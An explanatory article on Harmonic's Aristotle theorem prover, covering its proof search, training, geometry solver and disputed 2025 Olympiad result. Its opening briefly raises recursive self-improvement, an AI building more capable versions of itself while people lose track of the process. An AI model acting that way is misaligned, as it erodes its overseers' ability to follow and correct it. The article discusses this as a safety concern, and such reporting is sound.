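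Harmonic's website listed no safety policy among its legal documents in October 2026. Such a policy would state which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what it would do if it found one and who could stop a release. The site did list a privacy policy, terms of use and a disclosure about training data, which California law requires. In the disclosure, Harmonic states that its training data include public-domain, copyrighted and synthetic material and contain no personal information. The disclosure doesn't cover how people might misuse Aristotle.

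The closest Harmonic comes to a safety commitment is one of the four values on its website. The company writes that "humans must direct the progress of mathematics and science" and that it builds its tools accordingly. It doesn't name anyone responsible for upholding this value or explain how an outsider could check that it is upheld.

The case for a safety policy at Harmonic is stronger now than in 2024, when a small theorem-proving company might reasonably have thought it didn't need one. Aristotle can examine ordinary software, and a tool that finds flaws for a program's owner may also find them for an attacker. On a recruiting card from 2026, Harmonic also describes its method as combining theorem proving with "recursive self-improvement". In AI safety, that phrase usually means an AI that helps to build more capable versions of itself, while people gradually lose the ability to follow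 the process. Harmonic may only mean that Aristotle learns from proofs it has already found, as the company's paper describes, which is much less alarming. Harmonic could explain which it meant in a published policy.

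## How Aristotle searches for a proof

Harmonic described Aristotle's design in an October 2025 paper, *Aristotle*. The system had three parts: a search program that built Lean proofs step by step, a language model that planned in ordinary mathematical prose and broke hard theorems into lemmas, and a separate solver for plane geometry. Harmonic ran this version on the 2025 Olympiad problems. The company revises its systems often, and in February 2026 Achim told Cognitive Revolution that Aristotle "now looks quite different". He gave few details, so the paper is still the fullest account of how the system works.

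### States, actions and the graph

The search starts from Lean code that contains `sorry` and uses one large language model. Given a proof state, the model writes possible next steps (the policy) and estimates how promising the state is (the value function). The prompt is the same for both, apart from a marker that selects between them.

The prompt contains the current proof state, the steps that led to it and an informal proof if there is one. The Harmonic Team included the earlier steps because it found that the model then repeated itself less often and kept to a few coherent strategies. In theory these steps are unnecessary, since the state already holds everything the next tactic can use.

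Each step the model writes, called an action, is a piece of Lean text with one or more tactics, and it may include comments in English. Before writing an action, the model can reason at length in hidden text, which the system then discards. The comments stay in the prompt, so they act as notes for later steps. Early in training, Harmonic had to force the model to write comments, but later the model kept writing them under reinforcement learning alone. The Harmonic Team takes this as confirmation that the comments help. However, a model trained on its own commented proofs might keep the habit even if the comments did very little, and the paper has no comparison with a version that writes none.

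Aristotle can't list every possible line of Lean, so it samples some actions from the model and samples more as the search comes back to the same state. Lean runs each action and returns any goals left to prove. In the and/or example, `cases` left two goals, and Aristotle would make each a separate state.

Some goals can't be solved separately. Suppose a proof needs an even number x greater than 3, and the user has not yet chosen x. The two remaining goals, "x is even" and "x > 3", share an unknown, called a metavariable in Lean. A search that handled them separately might pick 2 for one and 5 for the other. Aristotle keeps such goals together in one state.

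Different sequences of proof steps often lead to the same state. To prove x + 0 = 1 · y, one can simplify the left side and then the right, or the right side and then the left, and both orders end at x = y. An ordinary search tree would contain two copies of that state, and the program might work on it twice. Aristotle merges states whose goals, assumptions and variable names match, which turns the tree into a graph. It also merges actions that have the same effect, such as two spellings of one tactic.

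With merging, updating the estimates after each step may involve every state in the graph instead of a single path through the tree. The Harmonic Team found that this did not slow the system down in practice. The graph can also contain loops, since one tactic may undo another. A proof with a loop would be circular, so Aristotle extracts a part of the graph that has no loops.

### Choosing what to try next

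A state needs only one successful action, because a single proof of a goal is enough. An action succeeds only if every state it produces has a proof.

When several actions are available from a state, the program has to divide its effort between those that have done well and those it has barely tried. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, handle this with a rule known as PUCT. In its standard form, the program gives each action a score and tries the one with the highest:

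score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average estimated success so far, here on a scale from 0 to 1. P is the probability the policy assigned to the action in advance. N is the number of tries from this state, n is the number of tries of this action, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the score of an action that has been tried many times depends mainly on Q.

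Here is an invented case with three tactics, c = 1 and N = 16, so that √N is 4.

| Tactic | Q | P | n | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 · 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 · 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 · 4 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.90 |

Tactic A has the best results and the policy rates it highest, but the program tries C next because one try is too few to judge C by. If the second try leaves C's average at 0.5, C's score falls to about 0.77 while A's rises slightly to 0.79, and the program goes back to A.

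Aristotle uses a variant of this rule. The Harmonic Team describes it in words but doesn't give the formula or its constants, even in the appendices. One difference is that Aristotle estimates P from samples instead of using the probability the language model assigns to each exact string of text. A good step that can be written in ten ways may have a low probability in each of them. With sampling, if the model writes 20 actions and six of them have the same effect, that effect gets a P of 0.3, even if all six are written differently.

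After choosing an action, the program works on the resulting state with the lowest plausible chance of success, because work on an easy case is wasted if another case from the same action can't be proved. If two states both have an estimate of 0.8, but the program has explored one thoroughly and the other hardly at all, it starts with the less explored one, which could still turn out to be very hard.

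This is the same logic as in a two-player game, where a player picks the best move assuming the opponent will find the most damaging reply. In a proof, the hardest remaining case takes the place of that reply.

The program can also try to prove that a goal is false. Tactics sometimes replace a goal with a stronger one that doesn't hold, for example that n² is greater than 2n for every positive whole number n. No search can prove this, but the counterexample n = 1 refutes it. Aristotle therefore gives every state with a single goal the extra option of proving the goal's negation. A successful disproof removes the state from the search, along with any action that depended on it.

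A disproof can be a useful result in itself. One exercise in the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook was to prove that 3 is not an isolated point of the set containing 3 and all numbers strictly between 1 and 2. But 3 is isolated, because no other member of the set lies within ½ of it, and Aristotle used that distance to disprove the claim.

Once the search finds a proof, Aristotle looks for a more efficient one in the graph, removes unnecessary steps and tidies the code. The result may still be ugly. Malcolm Sharpe, in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone* (2026), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, reported that Aristotle filled in simple gaps faster than he could, "though the proof scripts aren't very nice-looking". Finally, Aristotle writes the proof as a complete file and runs it through Lean, which checks for kernel errors and lists the axioms used.

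### Half a million processors

Language models run on graphics chips (GPUs), but Lean, which checks their steps, runs on ordinary processors, and machines with GPUs have too few of those. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes the separate service the company built for Lean to solve this problem. The service can run a Lean file or apply a tactic to a proof state. It can also save a state and load it on another machine, so hundreds of machines can explore different branches of one proof.

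To keep costs down, Harmonic rents the cheapest kind of cloud machine, which Google can take back at any moment. In the first version of the service, each connection depended on one machine, and the states saved on that machine were lost if Google reclaimed it. The engineers later found they could compress a state to about 8% of its size, small enough to send with every request, so any machine could do the work. They also replaced the standard routing software with their own, which sends each request to an idle processor and sends it again if the machine is lost.

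At one point during the Olympiad, nearly 500,000 processors were running Lean at once, and they were busy at least 95% of the time. The time a tactic takes varies greatly, but if the average were ten seconds, that many processors could test about three million tactics a minute. Harmonic doesn't give the average time per tactic or say how long the peak lasted.

### Breaking a theorem into lemmas

Searching step by step gets harder as proofs get longer, because the number of possible paths multiplies at every step. Aristotle's second part plans ahead, much as a person would, by turning an informal proof into a list of smaller results for the search to prove.

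An early example from Harmonic shows how an informal argument can guide a Lean proof. The problem, from the 2001 Olympiad, was to prove that ab + cd is not prime when four whole numbers a > b > c > d > 0 satisfy a certain equation. Harmonic gave Aristotle the problem in English, an informal solution, and the formal statement followed by `sorry`. Aristotle copied the sentences of the solution into the file as comments and wrote Lean code under each one. It proved the first rearrangement of the equation with one word, `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic. For the next identity, which a reader could check by multiplying out brackets, it used a stronger tactic with a long list of hints, several of which look irrelevant.

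People supplied the informal solution in that example. The 2025 system produces its own, in four stages:

1. The model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganizes the proof as a series of lemmas, each of which builds on the earlier ones and should have a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean checks the translations for errors, and the model corrects them using the error messages.

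At each stage the model can also review and edit its first answer. The search then tries to prove the lemmas before the theorem, and it can use any lemmas it has already proved. The Harmonic Team traces this strategy to Draft, Sketch, and Prove, an algorithm that other researchers published in 2023.

The informal proof usually has gaps, and some of its lemmas are mistranslated into Lean. Achim told Cognitive Revolution that the informal part makes "enormous quantities of mistakes" and that nobody should picture a clever human laying out a route. A mistranslated lemma may be false, in which case the search wastes time on it, or true but useless. Neither can make the final theorem wrong, because Lean checks the whole proof. Lean can't check whether the theorem's own statement was translated correctly, so people translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

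Achim also described the lemmas as a way of managing context. While the search works on one lemma, the model doesn't have to keep track of the rest of the argument. He said the lemmas are closer to challenging problems than to trivial facts, so the search still has to do much high-level reasoning.

If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and asks the model for a new list that keeps the proved ones. The Harmonic Team found that attempts usually failed either because the strategy was hopeless or because it was sound but the lemmas were still too large for the search. Aristotle also prompts the model to consider both possibilities, then repeats the cycle with the new list. For the Olympiad, Harmonic ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different informal proof, and let individual copies go through several rounds.

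The Harmonic Team writes in its paper that the pipeline's lemmas "meaningfully improve performance" compared with the search alone, but it doesn't give a measurement.

### Training on its own proofs

Harmonic further trains an existing language model by a method called expert iteration. The model and the search program try to prove a large collection of formal statements. Harmonic then trains the model on the proofs they find, which makes the next round of searching more effective. This works because a search that makes thousands of attempts can find steps that the model would rarely write on its first try. After training, the model writes such steps more readily, so more of the search can go toward harder problems.

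The value function also needs examples of failure, so Harmonic trains it on states that the search has proved and on nearby states that it has disproved or failed to prove after a lot of work. A state that the search failed to prove may still be provable, and if too many of these were counted as failures, the model could learn to abandon promising paths. The Harmonic Team does not report how accurate the value function's estimates are.

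Harmonic can also get many shorter training examples from one long proof. Every intermediate state has its own assumptions and goal, so it can stand as a small theorem with its own proof. Harmonic rewrites some of these states as if they were the main problem.

A system that learns from its own successes might learn bad habits, such as relying on brute force. Checking every case may take less computation than any other proof of an easy theorem, but learning to do this doesn't help with a theorem that has infinitely many cases. Achim told Cognitive Revolution that Harmonic tries to minimize the computation needed for future proofs, not just the current one. He compared this to net present value, which investors use to weigh future earnings against present costs. If two proofs both avoid brute force, Harmonic prefers the more efficient one.

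### Retraining in the middle of a problem

For large jobs, Aristotle keeps learning while it works, a method called test-time training. Most AI companies finish training a model before people use it, and the model doesn't change as it works. Aristotle makes a number of attempts at the main problem and its lemmas. If the problem is still unsolved, Harmonic retrains the model on those attempts and it tries again.

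The retraining teaches the model which tricks work on a problem, much as a mathematician learns them by spending a week on it. A trick that helped with a lemma in one proposed proof can help with a lemma in another. Retraining is especially useful when a project defines its own objects. Mathlib has thousands of ready-made facts about the integers, but a textbook that builds the integers from scratch may begin with a handful. The model then has to build longer arguments from very basic commands, and retraining makes it easier to repeat the combinations that worked.

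The Harmonic Team reports that, before the Olympiad, test-time training allowed Aristotle to solve difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of searching. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a particular component matters, but the paper doesn't give the number of problems, and the comparison doesn't count the computing used for retraining. A fairer comparison would let the original model use that extra computing for more attempts.

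### Yuclid and geometry

Aristotle's third part solves plane geometry problems outside Lean. It follows the approach of AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024. Its core is Yuclid, a program that Harmonic has released as open source.

Yuclid derives everything it can from a diagram. It has a set of geometric rules, for instance that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. It also turns facts about angles and lengths into equations and combines them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving linear equations by cancelling unknowns. New equations may allow another rule to apply, which gives further equations, and Yuclid continues until it reaches the desired conclusion or runs out of new facts.

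Most of the engineering in Yuclid is meant to speed up the repeated application of geometry rules. Before it starts, the program measures a numerical copy of the diagram and keeps only the rules that could hold there, so it doesn't try parallel-line rules on lines that cross. It also stores half-finished calculations and resumes them when new facts arrive. The Harmonic Team reports that Yuclid is up to 500 times faster than the equivalent part of the first AlphaGeometry.

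Harmonic also gave Yuclid a separate table of squared lengths, because Pythagoras' theorem is linear in the squares of a triangle's sides but not in the lengths themselves. Yuclid uses the same table for the more general fact that the lines AB and CD are perpendicular exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². Another extension, the law of sines, let the program solve one more test problem but made it about ten times slower, and Harmonic recommends leaving it off.

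Yuclid, Aristotle's deduction program for geometry, solves 17 of the 30 Olympiad problems in AG-30 in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core, with the numerical diagrams prepared in advance. It runs out of deductions on the other 13. Problems like these usually require an extra point or line, which AlphaGeometry uses a language model to suggest. The score of 17 is for Yuclid alone, and the paper gives no AG-30 score for Aristotle's complete geometry solver.

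Yuclid is separate from Lean, which makes it less clear what a user has to trust. The Harmonic Team requires a machine-verified solution for geometry too, but its paper doesn't explain how Yuclid's proofs are verified. If the check relies on Yuclid's own rules and equations, a user has to trust Yuclid in addition to, or instead of, Lean's kernel.

### One step at a time or the whole proof at once

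ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a system called Seed-Prover that also reached a gold-medal score in 2025 with formal proofs. Like Aristotle, it plans informally, divides problems into lemmas, reuses the lemmas it has proved and sends geometry to a specialized solver. But Seed-Prover generates a whole Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, while Aristotle writes one action at a time and receives the resulting state before writing the next.

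When a program builds a proof step by step, a mistake wastes little work, because Lean rejects a bad tactic at once and the program can try another from the same state. The program can also concentrate on the hardest branch and leave the easy ones for later. When a model writes the whole proof at once, an error near the top may ruin hundreds of lines below it. But the model can choose early steps that suit what comes later, and it needs to call Lean only once per draft. Aristotle's lemmas and comments seem designed to provide some of this ability to plan ahead, while Seed-Prover gets some of the feedback of a step-by-step prover by revising its proofs.

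Neither method has proved better. Both reached the same level at the same time, and the Harmonic Team notes that the two methods had traded the lead on other benchmarks over the previous two years. Seed-Prover's success shows that a formal system can win a medal without Aristotle's kind of search.

By 2026 agents were blurring the distinction between writing a proof step by step and writing it whole. The lecture slides *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* define an agent as a language model that repeatedly acts and receives feedback until it has solved the task or used up its budget. An agent can write a whole file, repair one line of it or look something up, as needed. In May 2026 Logical Intelligence (2026), a competitor of Harmonic, announced that its agent Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics contest. It reported 86% for a newer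 version of Seed-Prover. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they suggest that the choice between steps and whole proofs matters less than it did.

### What the paper leaves out

*Aristotle* contains no ablations, which are experiments in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. Readers therefore can't tell how many Olympiad problems the search would have solved without lemmas, or whether disproving goals saves more effort than it takes. This matters because Harmonic combined a very large model, many parallel copies, repeated revision and test-time training, and any one of these might account for most of the system's performance.

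The paper also omits the amount of computing used, including the number of GPUs, the hours of computing for training and for the contest, and the number of attempts per problem. Harmonic's figure of nearly 500,000 processors covers only the machines that ran Lean. The Harmonic Team lists "favorable scaling" among its main contributions, meaning that results improve well as computing increases, but includes no graph or table of results at different amounts of computing.

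Some of this secrecy is ordinary commercial caution, since competitors would gain from knowing the details. Anyone can check that the finished Lean proofs are valid without an ablation, however much compute it took to find them. But ablations are needed to support claims about why the system works or whether it is efficient.

### From search program to agent

Achim told Cognitive Revolution that Harmonic had "consolidated and improved" many parts of Aristotle since the Olympiad. The interviewer suggested that the search and the lemma system were converging, and Achim neither confirmed nor denied it. He said that users were uploading entire mathematics papers and running Aristotle on them several times, and that Harmonic was considering a "run again" button.

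In October 2026, Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct* called Aristotle "Fully Agentic". A user can give it a problem in English, or let it edit files directly in a Lean project or a code repository. The 2025 search filled the gaps in a block of Lean code. The newer system can still do this, but it can also work across many files. A developer guide from Eco, another company, includes a command that asks Aristotle to fill in every `sorry` in a project, and lists 24 hours as the longest it can work unattended. Harmonic has since added support for software in C and chip designs in Verilog, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

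Harmonic hasn't published a second paper explaining what happened to the original parts. The agent may still use the graph search to close difficult gaps, which would fit the 2025 paper's remark that it was suitable for larger reasoning systems. Harmonic may equally have replaced the search.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) contains the most detailed outside test of the newer behaviour. It compares Aristotle with the paper's own rival system, also called LeanMarathon, on formalizing the same two mathematics papers. On the first, about a result named after Erdős and Graham, Aristotle ran for seven turns over 40 hours and produced 751 lines of Lean with two gaps. On the second, it ran four times over 24 hours and returned a 24-line file whose only theorem still ended in `sorry`. The LeanMarathon system completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines.

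Two papers are a small sample, and the comparison was slightly uneven. After an earlier version of LeanMarathon left 26 gaps in the Erdős–Graham paper, its developers improved it before the final run, a chance Aristotle did not have. The failures still give some evidence of where long jobs go wrong. Aristotle's two gaps in the first paper were the paper's central estimate and a construction with nested intervals, the hardest parts of the argument. Its closing report listed both as unfinished and described them as the paper's "deepest mathematical content".

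## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and "gold-medal-equivalent"

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad. They sit two exams of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. A complete solution earns seven points, so a perfect score is 42. In July 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved five of that year's six problems. The company's paper, *Aristotle*, calls this performance "gold-medal-equivalent".

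"Gold-medal-equivalent" refers to a score. The organizers set the threshold for a gold medal each year, and about 8% of contestants reach it. In 2025 it was 35 points, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Five complete solutions earn exactly 35, so losing a single point would have meant a silver medal. Of the 630 students who competed, 26 scored higher than 35, including five with perfect scores. Aristotle did not sit the exam, and Harmonic calculated its score of 35 itself.

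### How Harmonic ran the test

Neither Harmonic nor any other AI company was an official contestant. Some companies arranged for the Olympiad's coordinators, who settle the students' marks, to grade their systems' answers. Harmonic relied on Lean to check its proofs. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* names no outside grader and states that the proofs "did not require human checking".

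Harmonic has not published the dates of its runs. The Harmonic Team mentions effects it observed "during the IMO", so at least some of the work probably took place then. The students sat the exams on 15 and 16 July, and Harmonic announced its result on 28 July, which left at most 13 days for the runs.

The closest outside examination of the result was *Harmonic* (Meiburg, Myers and Asher, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum that began within minutes of the announcement. Alex Meiburg had worked on Aristotle, but most of the other participants had no connection with the company. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked how long the whole process had taken. Achim had answered other questions two days earlier and returned to the discussion a week later, but neither he nor Meiburg answered hers.

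The conditions of Aristotle's run are better documented than its timing. The Harmonic Team says that people formalized only the problem statements. Aristotle then ran at full scale, using a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel copies and test-time training.

Some Olympiad problems ask contestants to find a number and then prove it is correct. Joseph Myers, an Olympiad coordinator who has formalized many of its problems, noticed that Harmonic's formal statements already contained these answers, and asked whether Aristotle had worked in "easy mode". Achim replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and passed no reasoning to the prover. According to the paper, that system was a language model with basic mathematical programming tools. People therefore did not supply the answers, but Aristotle's search for proofs started with the answers already in the formal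 statements.

### The solutions

Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale that runs up to 50. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists his ratings for the year:

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | solved |
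| 4 | Number theory | 15 | solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | not solved |

Problem 1 is about a triangle of points with whole-number coordinates. The contestant has to cover all the points with n lines and work out how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. A person only has to notice that once n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side, and removing it leaves the same problem in a smaller triangle. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which is easy to check.

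Human proofs typically use the fact that a line can cross at most two edges of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but awkward to state in Lean. The Harmonic Team reports that Aristotle instead used derangements, rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place, and that its proof was unlike most human ones the team had seen. Lean doesn't fully explain this approach, because Epoch AI found that the models from OpenAI and Google also used a lot of algebra on this problem, even though they wrote in English. Language models seem to be poor at picturing shapes, and algebra lets them avoid doing so.

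The detour made the proof long. Justin Asher measured it at 96,000 characters, about twice the length of the longest human-written Olympiad solution in a public collection he checked. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Myers, who wrote the two longest solutions in Mathlib's Olympiad archive, pointed out that reviewers had helped shorten them and that he had moved their more general lemmas into the main library. He also found Harmonic's proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's from the year before.

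The geometry solver handled Problem 2, and the Harmonic Team doesn't discuss the solution. The team's reference list says the public repository contains Lean proofs of Problems 1 to 5, but it doesn't explain how the output of a solver outside Lean became a Lean proof. The distinction matters to Myers, who argued that a geometry proof counts as informal if it depends on checking a diagram.

Problem 3 concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, with the condition that f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). The function f(n) = n qualifies, for example, because the difference is then zero. The task is to find the smallest c for which f(n) can never exceed c · n, and the answer is 4. Aristotle defined the set S of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1, and used it in several lemmas. Harmonic presents this as evidence that the system can invent useful definitions.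 The evidence is rather mild, because Epoch AI describes the problem as one that can be solved by doing the obvious thing, which here means trying prime numbers, and Chen's solution depends on whether f(p) = 1 for the odd primes.

In Problem 4, each number in a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the number before it (a proper divisor is any divisor except the number itself). Starting from 6, the sequence stays at 6, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Starting from 10, it goes to 8 and then to 7, where it stops, because 7 has only one proper divisor. The contestant has to find every starting number from which the sequence never stops.

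Aristotle's informal draft for this problem contained a mistake. It claimed that once the sequence fell, it would become strictly decreasing, and that an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers could do this only by eventually becoming constant. But one fall does not guarantee another, and a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant. The Harmonic Team explains that the draft used "decreasing" for sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point. Each of these needs its own formula in Lean, so translating the draft meant resolving the confusion. Aristotle kept the draft's main idea and filled the gap in the proof.

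This is the paper's best example of what formalization adds. A tired grader might forgive or overlook the error, since the final conclusion is right and the wording sounds normal.

Problem 5 is a game for two players, Alice and Bazza, who take turns choosing non-negative numbers. When Alice plays turn n, the sum of all the numbers so far must be at most λn. When Bazza plays turn n, the sum of their squares must be at most n. A player who can't move loses. The contestant must find the values of λ for which each player can force a win.

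Aristotle introduced the function f(k) = k√2 / (2k − 1), which appears nowhere in the problem. A plan for Alice shows where such a function can come from. She chooses 0 every time until her k-th turn, then chooses a number so large that Bazza has no legal reply:

1. By then Bazza has moved k − 1 times. If the squares of his numbers add up to q, then q is at most 2k − 2, and the numbers themselves add up to at most √((k − 1)q).
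2. Alice leaves him without a move if her number is greater than √(2k − q), because the squares then add up to more than 2k.
3. Her own limit on that turn is λ(2k − 1). The plan is certain to work if this is greater than √((k − 1)q) + √(2k − q) for every q that Bazza could have reached.
4. That expression is largest when q = 2k − 2, where it equals k√2. Dividing by 2k − 1 gives the condition λ > f(k).

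As k grows, f(k) falls towards 1/√2, or about 0.707, so Alice can win for any λ above 1/√2 if she waits long enough. Aristotle first used calculus to prove the upper bound in step 4, and later replaced this with a single automated tactic for inequalities. The formal statement presumably included the answer 1/√2 from the start, but it did not include the function that leads to it.

Neither Aristotle nor any of the other systems that scored 35 points that year solved Problem 6. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, though a natural first guess is 4,048. Finding the answer is hard, even without proving that no smaller number works. Achim posted Harmonic's formal statement of the problem with the answer left blank, so it isn't clear whether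 Aristotle's answer-finding system ever proposed the right number.

### Calculations that the kernel did not check

Harmonic wrote in its announcement that Lean had verified every solution "down to foundational axioms". Martin Dvořák noticed within hours that this was not quite true. The proof of Problem 3 and both of Harmonic's proofs of Problem 4 depended on an extra axiom because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a calculation as compiled code and whose result the kernel accepts without checking.

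The calculations were trivial. Meiburg counted one in Problem 3, which confirmed that 2 divides 8 exactly three times. He found four in the first proof of Problem 4, including a check that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements, and eleven in the second. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, read them and thought they were correct, but found two worrying. Harmonic's hand-written statement of Problem 4 used an unsafe method to pick items from a list, so the compiled code sometimes tried to read an item that didn't exist, reported a failure and continued with a default value.

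Myers argued that if a person has to review part of a proof, it counts as an informal solution, however much of it is in Lean. Achim defended the tactic as powerful and said that Harmonic could switch it off with little loss of performance. It would have been better to do so before the announcement. The mathematics is not in doubt, since nobody disputes that 2 divides 8 three times. But by Myers's standard, Harmonic had formal proofs of at most three problems, and a person checked the other two.

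Bhavik Mehta found two more faults in the published files. The formal statements that Harmonic listed separately did not match the ones in its solutions, and running Lean's usual build command on the whole project did not check any of the solutions. Dvořák reported that everything compiled on his computer. These are minor organizational errors, but they are awkward because the result's main appeal is that anyone can check it.

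### Four laboratories

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and ByteDance also announced results on the 2025 problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) describe Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on his weblog about how OpenAI ran its test, and ByteDance Seed (2025) published a breakdown by problem.

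| System | Form of proof | Grader | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean, with a separate geometry solver | Lean, run by Harmonic | not disclosed, at most 13 days | 35 by Harmonic's count |
| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | English | Olympiad coordinators | within the 4.5-hour limit | 35 |
| Experimental model (OpenAI) | English | three former medalists | two sessions of 4.5 hours | 35 |
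| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Lean, with a separate geometry solver | Olympiad organizers | three days | 30, and a fifth problem after four more days |

In its paper, Harmonic credits ByteDance's Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, but the certified score was 30, which is a silver. Seed-Prover found the right construction for Problem 1 in time, which earned two points, but completed the proof only after the extra four days. If those days disqualify ByteDance from gold, Harmonic's own claim to gold depends on a running time it has never disclosed.

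The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) reports Harmonic's claim that Aristotle was the first AI system to formally verify all its solutions. In its press release, issued the day it launched a phone app, Harmonic more carefully called Aristotle "among the first" to reach gold level with formal proofs. ByteDance had announced its five solutions on 23 July, five days before the release.

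Luong and Lockhart note that the Olympiad confirmed Gemini's answers but did not examine the model or the process behind them. Google had given the model good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on approaching the contest. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, but the Olympiad's graders did not mark its answers.

### Whether formal proofs make the result stronger

The Harmonic Team argues that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard as writing one, so a machine-checked proof is worth more. Readers of OpenAI's proofs have to trust three graders or regrade them, while readers of Aristotle's can run Lean to check them. In June 2025, before the contest, Myers and Rute (2025) discussed how to mark AI entries, and Myers agreed that formal proofs were easier to mark as long as nobody wanted partial credit and the formal statements were correct.

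For five Olympiad problems, this advantage is small. The contest has experienced graders and settled standards, and its president said the graders found most of Gemini's solutions easy to follow. A 96,000-character Lean file is no easier to understand than a page of English, even if it is easier to trust. The advantage is much greater for proofs that are too long for people to grade.

The main objection is that Harmonic's staff did part of the work when they translated the problems into Lean. Gemini and OpenAI's model were given the same text as the students. A translator has to decide how to represent a triangle of points or a list of divisors, and some choices make a proof far easier than others. Myers's version of Problem 1, for example, uses real lines in the plane, and he expected that proving it would require additions to Mathlib. Lean Reservoir's *IMO Lean formalization conventions*,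 a set of rules for writing Olympiad problems in Lean, warns that a comparison may be biased if each entrant writes its own statements. Myers believed the Olympiad was ready to supply a common Lean version in 2025, but the AI companies it dealt with wanted the problems only in English.

Even so, the only hint a translated statement gives about the proof is its choice of representation, and no one in the forum discussion gave an example of a statement that made a problem easy. Including the final answer helps more, at least on Problems 3 and 5, where a student has to discover what to prove. But Aristotle's companion system found those answers, not people.

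Time and the number of attempts are more serious differences. The students and OpenAI's model had nine hours in all. Aristotle had an unknown number of days and could try as many proofs as its computers allowed, because Lean would reject the bad ones. Epoch AI points out that the English-language models had one submission per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap, and it considers this reliability the year's real achievement. Harmonic's test could not measure that ability, because Aristotle could rely on Lean to catch its errors.

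Harmonic therefore has better evidence that its proofs are correct, apart from the few calculations that Lean didn't check, but Google's and OpenAI's results are better evidence that an AI can do what a gold medalist does in the exam.

### Before and after 2025

Harmonic's first public measure of progress was miniF2F, a collection of 488 school-contest problems written in formal languages, some from past Olympiads. In July 2024 the company reported that Aristotle had solved 90% of it. The score is now only of historical interest. The problems were old and public, so a model could have seen solutions during training, and by July 2025 ByteDance Seed described the benchmark as almost solved. A new Olympiad is a more reliable test because nobody outside the contest has seen the problems beforehand.

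Also in July 2024, Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and its geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, which together scored 28 points. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), that was a silver, one point short of gold. Experts translated the problems into Lean, and the systems ran for two to three days. This is a closer precedent for Aristotle than anything OpenAI did, and Harmonic clearly outscored it.

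It is less clear that Aristotle was better at mathematics than AlphaProof. AlphaProof had solved a problem that Chen rated 40 for difficulty, while the hardest problem Aristotle solved was rated 25. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50. Epoch AI calls this bad luck for Harmonic, which had no chance to show that its system could beat AlphaProof on a hard problem.

A year later, the contest was no longer a useful test of the best systems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote, each announced a perfect score of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. The organizers graded the companies' solutions.

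Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math also scored 42 when he tested them on the problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that AI agents based on Claude graded the answers in his test, so these scores carry less weight than the two official ones.

Neither report mentions Harmonic, and the timeline on the company's website has no Olympiad entry for 2026. Harmonic may have tried the problems privately, but it does not seem to have announced a score.

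## Aristotle as a tool for mathematicians

An Olympiad problem is clearly stated and known to have a fairly short proof. A research mathematician often has neither advantage, and how she uses Aristotle depends on how far she has got. She may have a plan, with the definitions and lemmas already stated in Lean, and want Aristotle to fill in the proofs. She may have a complete proof in prose and want it formalized. Or she may have an open question. People say that Aristotle "solved" the problem in all three cases, but only answering an open question produces a new theorem.

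### The interface and Aristotle Agent

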